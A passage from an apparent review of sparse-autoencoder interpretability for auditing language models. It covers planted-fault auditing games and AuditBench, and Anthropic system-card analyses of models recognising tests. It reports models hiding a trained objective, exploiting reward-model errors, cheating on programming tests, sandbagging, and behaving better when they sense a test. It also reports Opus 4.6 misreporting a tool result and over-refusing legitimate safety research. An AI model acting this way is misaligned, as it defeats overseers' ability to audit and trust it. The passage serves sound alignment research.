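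The encryption meaning of the word might still have been confusing the model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this by removing the feature at every token. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy on the keys prompts should have risen towards the level of the other prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

Two further checks weakened the case for the feature. A classifier trained on the original activation vectors predicted failure as well as one trained on the top 100 features, with an AUROC of 0.93 for both. When the researchers regenerated the prompts with four other random seeds, the keys prompts still failed between 75% and 93% of the time across all five runs, but a different feature ranked first with each new seed.

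The ablation covered one feature at one layer. Several features together could still cause the failures, or the damage could happen before layer 8. The audit did find a condition under which the model fails, since the strange label led the researchers to a word that cut accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. Sorting the failures by object would have found the same thing without an SAE. When the researchers left out the keys prompts, only five features still differed significantly, so the original 146 differences mostly reflected one word.

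### Features that predict wrong answers

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger causal claim about hallucination. It scores features in Gemma 2 9B by multiplying each feature's activation by how much its direction favours the wrong answer's token over the correct one. It describes the 100 highest-scoring features as "mechanistically responsible" for moving the model away from the facts, and trains a classifier on them to detect hallucinations. The score measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers, and does not show whether changing the feature would change the answer.

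*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) made that check on two small Gemma 3 models, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. SAE features predicted which answers would be wrong with an average AUROC of 0.72. The researchers asked each question in three formats and with the options in several orders, then rejected features that depended heavily on the format, the order, the correct letter or the topic. Of 81,304 candidate features, 2,205 met all the requirements, and further selection left 55 to test.

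They changed one feature at a time and compared the results with those for random active features and for an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' method. The margin in the table is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the strongest wrong one:

| Features and where they were changed | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Average size of change in margin |
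|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question and options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random, question and options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected, final token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, final token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE, final token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

On the question and options, the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The difference is statistically significant, but the selected features also turned about as many correct answers into wrong ones. The HalluSAE features moved the margin much more without correcting significantly more answers. A large effect on the model's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a feature explains its mistakes.

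Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report that 95.5% of the HalluSAE features failed their check for formatting and topic effects. The check rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth on at least one of four measures, so about 59% of all features would fail if the measures were unrelated. The HalluSAE features failed more often than that, but this does not mean that 95.5% of them are artefacts. The adapted method also used fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones.

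### Features for reasoning

When a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, a researcher might look for reasoning features that are active in its correct solutions but missing from the failed one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether such features respond to reasoning. The researchers selected features that were much more active on written reasoning than on other text. For each feature, they took a few of the words that activated it most and inserted them into passages without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, these insertions activated 45% to 90% of the features.

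Another language model helped examine the remaining features. It wrote passages that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the features stopped firing. No feature passed every test. The standard was demanding, since a feature had to ignore typical reasoning words and stay active under any paraphrase that kept the logic. A small steering experiment also barely changed the models' benchmark results.

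A feature labelled "self-correction" might be inactive in a wrong solution only because the model did not write "wait". Increasing the feature's activation could make the model write "wait" more often without making it check its work. To test whether the word is enough to activate the feature, researchers could add "wait" to the failed solution, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the activation again.

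## Do features uncover faults that researchers planted on purpose?

In ordinary debugging, nobody knows the true cause of a fault, so researchers can't check whether a plausible explanation based on features is correct. To get around this, they train a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen, give it to investigators who don't know what is wrong, and compare the investigators' answer with the fault they planted. They call this an auditing game.

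### A model trained to please its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic ran with a modified version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted fault concerned reward models. Companies often train a chatbot with a second model, called a reward model, that learns to imitate people's ratings and then scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models make systematic errors, and a chatbot that had information about these errors could exploit them in ways that harm its users.

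The researchers invented 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalise answers that tell people to see a doctor. They first trained Claude on AI-written documents, such as company memos and paper abstracts, that presented the errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, so that it would learn to keep it hidden.

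The finished model exploited the other five errors too, although it had only read about them. It also exploited new ones that the researchers described in a news article in its prompt. It had therefore learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, which is more general than 47 separate habits. It usually didn't admit this when questioned.

### What the four teams found

Four teams had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five untrained behaviours, and list any other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to attribute the verses to the reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

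Teams 1 to 3 received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample contained 4.5 million sequences, about 450 of which (0.01%) came from the invented documents. Finding those documents mattered most, because the rest of the list was then easy to get. "Prefilling" in the table means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden objective | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
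|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilling | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilling and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1, a single researcher, ran the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and inspected the features that fired on the full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 features before finding one that fired on the invented documents.

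Team 2 noticed a feature that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film at the end of an unrelated answer. Features with similar decoder directions led the team to odd tags that the organisers had accidentally left in the training data, and prefilling answers with these tags exposed more strange behaviour. The team then wrote a prompt listing everything it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

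Team 3 prefilled answers with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the invented source of the errors. Before searching the data for those terms, the team found a document by searching for an unusual name it had noticed. Marks and colleagues consider the name an accident of how they generated the documents, but think the planned searches would have worked immediately.

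The times are weak evidence that SAEs speed up an audit. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, but they split it after a member in New York found the documents on the first morning, before most of the Californian members were awake. They made that person Team 1 and everyone else Team 2, so Team 1 was a separate team only because its member succeeded quickly. Team 3, without SAEs, needed about a third of Team 2's researcher-hours.

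### Hidden knowledge or a search engine?

The features helped because researchers could look up the texts on which they fired, and those texts included the invented documents. Marks and colleagues tested whether semantic search could also find these documents. In semantic search, a small separate model turns the query and every document into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity to the query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, an invented document ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model, so Team 1's success does not show that the features revealed something hidden in the model.

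Other results are harder to reproduce with a search. When the query was an example of the misbehaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, semantic search usually failed, but features about the reward-model errors were still among the active ones. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features fired on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. The marker itself has nothing to do with reward models, so this is better evidence that the SAE picked up knowledge inside the model. But the researchers already knew the answer when they did this analysis, and they thought of examining the marker only after seeing such a feature fire there. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help an audit, but that more blind tests are needed to establish whether it does in practice.

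All three winning teams had access to the training data, which explains much of their success. Team 3 never used the model's weights, so the data was its main advantage over Team 4, which identified less than 15% of the behaviours. The comparison is imperfect because Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and experience. Still, without the data, Team 4 could not rule out the simpler explanation that Anthropic had trained the model directly to show each odd behaviour.

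The task was possible without the data, since the model would describe the errors if asked about the Oxford study. A company auditing its own model would also normally have the data. But a real objective may emerge from many sources without any document stating it, and then neither an SAE nor a search could lead auditors to a text that reveals it.

### Replacing the teams with an automated investigator

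The game is hard to repeat with people, because nobody can play it again after learning the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search the training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The study found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to solving the game.

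Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested simpler secrets. One model gave hints about a word it would not say, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A small language model acted as auditor and was told what kind of secret to look for. It received a conversation, with or without information from inside the model being audited.

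To choose which SAE features to show the auditor, the researchers calculated

score = average activation × log(1/d),

where d is how often the feature fires in a large body of text. A feature with an average activation of 2 that fires on 10% of tokens scores 4.6. One with an average activation of 1 that fires on 0.01% of tokens scores 9.2, so the formula favours rare features.

On ordinary questions, information from inside the models improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the unmodified models generally did not help, so the improvement came from the planted secret. Lists of tokens worked better than feature labels, which were often too broad to identify a specific word.

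Prefilling worked even better. When the researchers asked directly about the secret, prefilling let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Features were less useful here because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret, so an auditor who reads features only from refusals may miss a secret that would show up in an ordinary answer.

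### AuditBench

The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

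The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The SAE tool ran 50 standard prompts through the model under investigation, took the 50 most active features at each token, and filtered out those that concerned only grammar or did not fit a common theme.

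With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Automated versions of prefilling and having the model write the user's messages reached 51.6% and 53.2% respectively. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

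SAE features did help in particular cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and eight of 16 with SAEs. The list of SAE features included some for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activation vectors, led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the automated prompting tools did so in 15 of 16 each.

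Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so the SAE could describe a planted behaviour only with features learned before the behaviour existed. In Anthropic's game, by contrast, the SAEs were trained on data that included the invented documents. This difference may partly explain why SAEs did worse on AuditBench.

### When the investigator has the evidence and misses it

A tool can produce the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

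This kind of failure is easy to overlook when the person evaluating a tool already knows which fault was planted. A feature about programming formats is an obvious clue to that person, but the investigator sees it in a long list and has to guess which of many possible faults it points to.

Another cause of the gap is that the investigator underuses some tools. When a tool required it to write its own openings for the model to continue, the investigator never used that tool in two-thirds of the runs, though the automated version was the most successful of all. Tools can also distract the investigator with false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and success fell to 22.3% as the investigator pursued these. A more capable investigator than Haiku might narrow the gap.

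*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The investigating team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. When the researchers examined features afterwards, some of the most active ones looked suspicious, but the strength of one corresponded only weakly to how much the model was underperforming. They remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

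### Are planted faults unusually easy to read?

A fault planted by training on a small, uniform dataset may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models with planted facts, secrets or preferences. They ran random web text, unrelated to the planted subjects, through each model before and after the planting and averaged the differences in activations at the first five tokens. An AI agent was given these differences translated into words, along with text the model generated when steered with them. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

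The cause seems to be overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its loss by always representing that subject. Adding even a tenth as much unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces substantially, and broad chat training left few or none. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. They had not mixed in unrelated conversations, and tools that read the model's internals looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

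Mixing in other data may not be enough to make a test realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small models, among them a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still identified the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as easy in the other four.

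The quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers built them into a model's original training instead of adding them at the end. They were also harder to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones, but a tool's success on one planted fault is clearly a poor guide to its success on the same fault planted differently.

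### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to test tools on faults that nobody planted. An AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

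Researchers can check predictions against the results of these experiments. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, Claude could also make up to five requests to read the audited model's active features and their labels, each covering up to 32 tokens. Claude predicted no better with the features than from the conversation alone. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders didn't help either. The result was the same for a second audited model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

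Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they introduce something that doesn't belong. If a feature for gold fires in a conversation that never mentions gold, an auditor has a good clue to the secret word. The cause of a natural fault, however, is often already in the prompt. An auditor learns little from a feature about minimum and maximum values when the prompt contains the words "min" and "max". A list of active features also doesn't show which of them led to the error. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive.

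Most of the behaviours in the test were simple. More sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The test also excluded steering and ablation, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude was supposed to predict.

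## What can features say about thousands of responses at once?

An auditor who can read a conversation may learn little from its features, but nobody can read every answer a chatbot gives in a week. Features can index a collection that large. Each response becomes a row in a table with a column for every feature, and researchers search the table for unexpected patterns.

Jiang and colleagues published a toolkit for analysing large sets of responses in December 2025. They run each response through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record every feature's highest activation. For most purposes they reduce this to a 1 if the feature fired anywhere in the response and a 0 if it didn't. They encode each response only once and can reuse the resulting row of values in every later comparison.

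### Comparing models' answers

Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of Grok-4 and nine other recent models to the same 1,000 chat prompts. For each feature, they took the share of Grok's responses in which it fired and subtracted the highest share for any other model. A feature that fired in 60% of Grok's responses and at most 35% of any other model's would have a difference of 25 points. They used the responses to relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then judged whether each response had each proposed property.

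Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. It also tended to point out ambiguities. One riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 replied that nobody had mentioned a basket and offered several interpretations. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases such as "Of course!" 51 percentage points more often than any other model.

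A difference like this depends on the choice of control. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a structured, step-by-step analysis of programming problems 22 percentage points more often when a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated than when it had no system prompt. A prompt stating that the model was "being deployed in production" raised a very similar property by 18 points, so much of the effect may come from adding any such message, rather than from telling the model it is being evaluated.

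Jiang and colleagues also tried the comparison without an SAE. Gemini read the competing responses to each prompt and listed their differences, which the researchers then either summarised or clustered. The table shows how many tokens the language models processed in total:

| Comparison | With SAE features | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
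| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

In comparisons of many models, the judge confirmed a larger share of the hypotheses based on features than of those from other methods. With only two sets of responses, the methods did about equally well. The clustering method also found Grok's offers of further help, and measured almost the same difference. The methods were also tested on datasets with known differences, where a correct description scores 1 and a related one 0.5. Features scored 0.75 for film genres, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5 without features, and 0.80 for changes of tone, compared with 0.78. The main advantage of features here is therefore their lower cost in large comparisons.

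Features also help researchers search texts by style as well as subject. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary semantic search retrieved a document about loops, while feature-based search retrieved one that kept repeating the same French words.

### From a correlation to a test of the model

The toolkit can also reveal properties that unexpectedly occur together. If features i and j fire in shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the texts, and both fire in a share pᵢⱼ, their normalised pointwise mutual information is

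NPMI = ln(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ)) / (−ln pᵢⱼ).

Normalised pointwise mutual information is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose each feature fires in 10 of 1,000 texts, and they fire together in nine. The score is ln(0.009/0.0001) / (−ln 0.009), or about 0.96. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

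They used this method on the data that the Allen Institute for AI's model Tulu-3 had learned from during fine-tuning:

1. They encoded 10,000 prompts and answers. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers.
2. They read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".
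3. They looked for further feature differences within the dataset and arrived at five properties of a prompt that might trigger the sentence. These included having several parts and featuring a character.
4. They wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu-3. The model used the sentence when a mathematics problem had several parts and a character, and sometimes did so for programming questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares Tulu-3's base model, never used it.

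The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the training answers. A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed it. A count of common phrases might have found the sentence, but would not have connected it with characters or multi-part questions.

The evidence that Tulu-3 learned this habit comes from the fourth step, which doesn't depend on the SAE. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check when features suggested that newer OpenAI models increasingly personify objects in role-play. They generated 185 new role-play prompts, and a judge confirmed the trend. GPT-5 personified objects almost every time.

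### The text and the model that wrote it

As with any reader model, Llama's features describe the text Grok wrote, not how Grok produced it. If two models give the same false answer to the same prompt, one by mistake and the other to deceive, Llama's features will be identical for both.

The Tulu-3 study gives more evidence about causes because the researchers had the training data and could run the model on new prompts. It shows which prompts elicit the sentence and where the habit probably came from, but not which of Tulu-3's internal features produce it.

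### Predicting clicks, ratings and political parties

When each text has an outcome attached, researchers can look for features that predict it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, did this for clicks on headlines, star ratings in restaurant reviews, and the party of speakers in the US Congress. They turned each text into a single vector with an OpenAI embedding model and trained a small SAE with roughly a thousand features on those vectors. They then used regression to select the 20 features that best predicted the outcome, and GPT-4o to label them.

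For the final test, GPT-4o-mini read texts that the researchers had set aside and marked whether each one fitted each label. Of the 60 hypotheses across the three datasets, 45 were statistically significant predictors, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three rival methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. The website had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article, but the two could differ in several ways, so these properties did not necessarily cause the difference in clicks.

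On the speeches, the method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. Two methods that relied more heavily on language models cost $11.02 and $69.92 and took about 10 and 15 hours, even though they used fewer than a fifth as many speeches. BERTopic, which groups texts by topic, cost $0.19 and produced 23 confirmed hypotheses across the three datasets.

Testing the label separately matters because a feature can predict the outcome better than its description does. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that

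|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(q₁, q₂),

where precision is how often the feature fires when the label fits, recall is how often the label fits when the feature fires, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of texts where the label doesn't fit and where the feature doesn't fire. Suppose the feature and the label each apply to 5% of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The bound is then 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If S is 0.16 for the feature, it is at least 0.05 for the label. With precision and recall of 0.8 the bound rises to 0.21, and the label might predict nothing.

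The same approach can show what a chatbot's training rewards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict which response people prefer. They found that toxic responses had high win rates and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had low ones.

### Finding text that one model predicts better

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compare how well two models predict existing text. For each of about 80 million words, they combine a vector describing the word in context with the probability each model gave it. They train an SAE with 3,000 features on these combined vectors, giving the two probabilities extra weight so the SAE doesn't ignore them. They keep a feature if, among the words that activate it most strongly, the median difference between the models' probabilities exceeds 0.1 or one model's probability is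 typically more than 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels that group of words.

The results show differences that don't appear in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse overall than the base version at predicting the collection, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, many of which involved conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at predicting old or phonetic spellings, such as "wood" for "would".

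A model can predict a word well without writing it often, so Tjuatja and Neubig also had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B generate 500 texts each. They tested eight predictions about which model would use a given string more often, and six were significant at the 5% level. Unlike a reader model's features, BehaviorBox includes information from the models being compared, but only their output probabilities, so it doesn't show how either model calculated them.

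### Testing thousands of features at once

A search through thousands of features will turn up some differences by chance. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ between two groups. Suppose a researcher tests each feature at the 5% level and detects all 100. About 495 of the other 9,900 will also pass, so about 83% of the 595 findings will be false.

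The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 here. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it misses many real differences. Carlson instead limits the chance of five or more false findings to 5%, and uses resampling to account for correlations between features. He applied this method to a survey experiment on how people explain inflation, with 758 responses and 5,420 features. The Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings and his method gave 162, of which at least 158 are probably real.

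However, several findings may describe the same thing. Carlson also reanalysed an experiment in which some professionals, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT while writing an email. He obtained 128 findings from 138 emails, but three were features for the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well". In his simulations, the method controlled errors except in the smallest samples, so a result from so few emails deserves more caution.

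Movva and colleagues avoid most of the multiple-testing problem by selecting features on one set of texts and testing only 20 labels on another, with a significance threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Others can do the same if they have enough data for two separate sets.

The other studies have weaker protection against chance differences. Jiang and colleagues consider only features whose frequency differs by at least 3 percentage points. For a feature that fires in half of the responses, a 3-point gap between two sets of 1,000 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which would often occur by chance. Their judge rereads the same responses, so it can catch a wrong label but not a chance difference. This limitation hardly matters for a gap of 46 points, but they also count differences of just over 1 point as confirmed. Only three of Tjuatja and Neubig's six significant results would remain significant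 after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

A real difference between groups of responses can still mislead if the groups differ in some other way. If one chatbot receives more programming questions, features for code will fire more often on its answers, even if other chatbots would answer the same questions in the same way. Giving every model the same prompts solves this. When that is impossible, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts Movva and colleagues' selection step to account for variables the researcher specifies.

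### Are SAEs better for discovery?

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), the same five researchers who studied headlines and speeches, make a general case for using SAEs this way. They distinguish between acting on a known concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic, and discovering a concept that nobody has specified. They argue that the most prominent negative results for SAEs concern known concepts, where good alternatives exist. A researcher can detect a known concept by training a probe on the original activation vectors, which contain at least as much information as the SAE's version of them, but a probe can't discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

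They add that unreliable features do less harm when researchers are looking for hypotheses than when they are building detectors. If a feature fires on only two-thirds of the headlines that express surprise, a detector built on it would miss the other third. But a researcher looking for hypotheses needs the feature only to suggest the idea of surprise, and can then have people or a language model label every headline for it.

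Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts, such as those used in steering, the more important problem. Fresh labelling also removes false leads but cannot recover a concept that the SAE missed. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire had removed many harmful features before releasing it. An audit that used this SAE to look for dangerous content could therefore miss it.

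The AuditBench experiments fit the argument less well. The investigator had to find a planted behaviour without knowing what it was, which counts as discovery, yet SAE features gave it little help. This is possibly because the investigator saw features from only 50 prompts and had no outcome or comparison group to rank them by. Movva and colleagues had thousands of texts and a known outcome for each, so they could discard most features before anyone had to interpret them.

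## What have features shown in safety tests of commercial models?

A company that trains its own models can also train SAEs for them and compare versions saved at different stages of training. Anthropic reports such results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. These models are finished products, and nobody deliberately planted their faults. However, Anthropic trained the models, the SAEs and the tools that interpret them, and outsiders can't repeat the analyses because it has not released the weights.

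### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an examination of the model's internals before release, which the company believes was the first for a leading model. In tests that tempted the model to do something wrong, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and when it wrote this, it rarely misbehaved. This raised concerns that the model might behave worse in real use and that it might also recognise tests without mentioning them.

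The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They compared an early version with the final one and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. On four tests of misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. One, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the tests. On ordinary documents, the features' average activation hardly changed.

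For one test, the researchers encoded only the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. But the top ten features for that test also included ones for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code, so someone had to decide which features mattered. The researchers chose four to follow up, and people rewrote the automatic labels for those four.

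To find out whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted their directions, one at a time, at every token. They did the same with six other SAE features and with four directions that they had found by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The table gives the highest rate of misconduct that any of these directions produced:

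| Test | Answers that mention a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Highest misconduct after suppression | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the invented temptations, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of them led to misconduct. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength had less effect on how often the model mentioned tests and caused no misconduct, so the result was not just a general effect of disturbing the model. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions. In one case, it used data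 marked as off limits and wrote that doing so broke the rules.

Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. The evidence for this partial effect is reasonable, but the researchers chose steering strengths that gave the largest effect without making the text incoherent. Suppressing the features may therefore have changed the model's behaviour more than the features do at their natural strength.

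The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake", so suppressing it might also make the model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features appear to be about ethics. This argument is more convincing for the prompts than for a feature that promotes "fraud".

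The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They had an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, respond to each of the 100 invented temptations ten times. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation between answers.

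### Claude Opus 4.6 and the wrong tool result

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the researchers again suppressed the model's representation of being tested, but used directions derived from contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. One of the four directions made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero in tests. The researchers also compared versions from different stages of training and did not find the sharp rise in test-related features seen in Sonnet 4.5.

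Researchers used SAE features more to explain individual answers. In one automated test, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception activated, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

They traced the answer with an attribution graph, which links features across layers much like the sparse feature circuits described earlier. Attention to the tool's result favoured a number ending in 92, while attention to the question favoured one ending in 91, because the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. The model wrote its own answer instead of the tool's, and the deception features fired on tokens after this corrected number.

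The features therefore did not explain where 491 came from, although someone who saw only a list of features for the whole answer might have taken them for the cause. They may still have been meaningful, since an activation oracle also described the answer as deceptive at that point. The model may have represented its statement as false once it had made it. The graph explains the number but not why the model didn't mention the discrepancy.

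In a second case, a feature revealed an assumption that was not visible in the text. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and later mentioned vodka. A feature for Russia began firing at the word "next", before the mention of vodka. Unlike the Chinese-language feature in the Qwen example, this one fired before the model had written anything, so the switch to Russian could not have caused it. The activation oracle found similar early signs of the new language in four other conversations. These are good reasons to think that the model had guessed the writer's native language, but Anthropic does not describe suppressing the feature to test whether the model would then have replied in English.

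In one test, Opus 4.6 also refused about 14% of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, compared with around 60% for the previous generation. One of the refused requests was for software to make safety tests look more realistic, so that a model could not recognise them. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour fired on the request itself. Anthropic takes this as support for its view that the model mistook legitimate research for misuse. That is plausible, but the request was about concealing something from a model, so features for deception might have fired even if Opus 4.6 had agreed to help.

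During training, the researchers monitored features related to being tested. One group fired for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. The model had usually written that it might be in a test, so a text search could have found many of the same cases. Some were still useful to know about because they occurred when a task was broken, for example when a database was empty or the model had to prove a false theorem.

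### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

By April 2026, Anthropic had turned this monitoring into a larger system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
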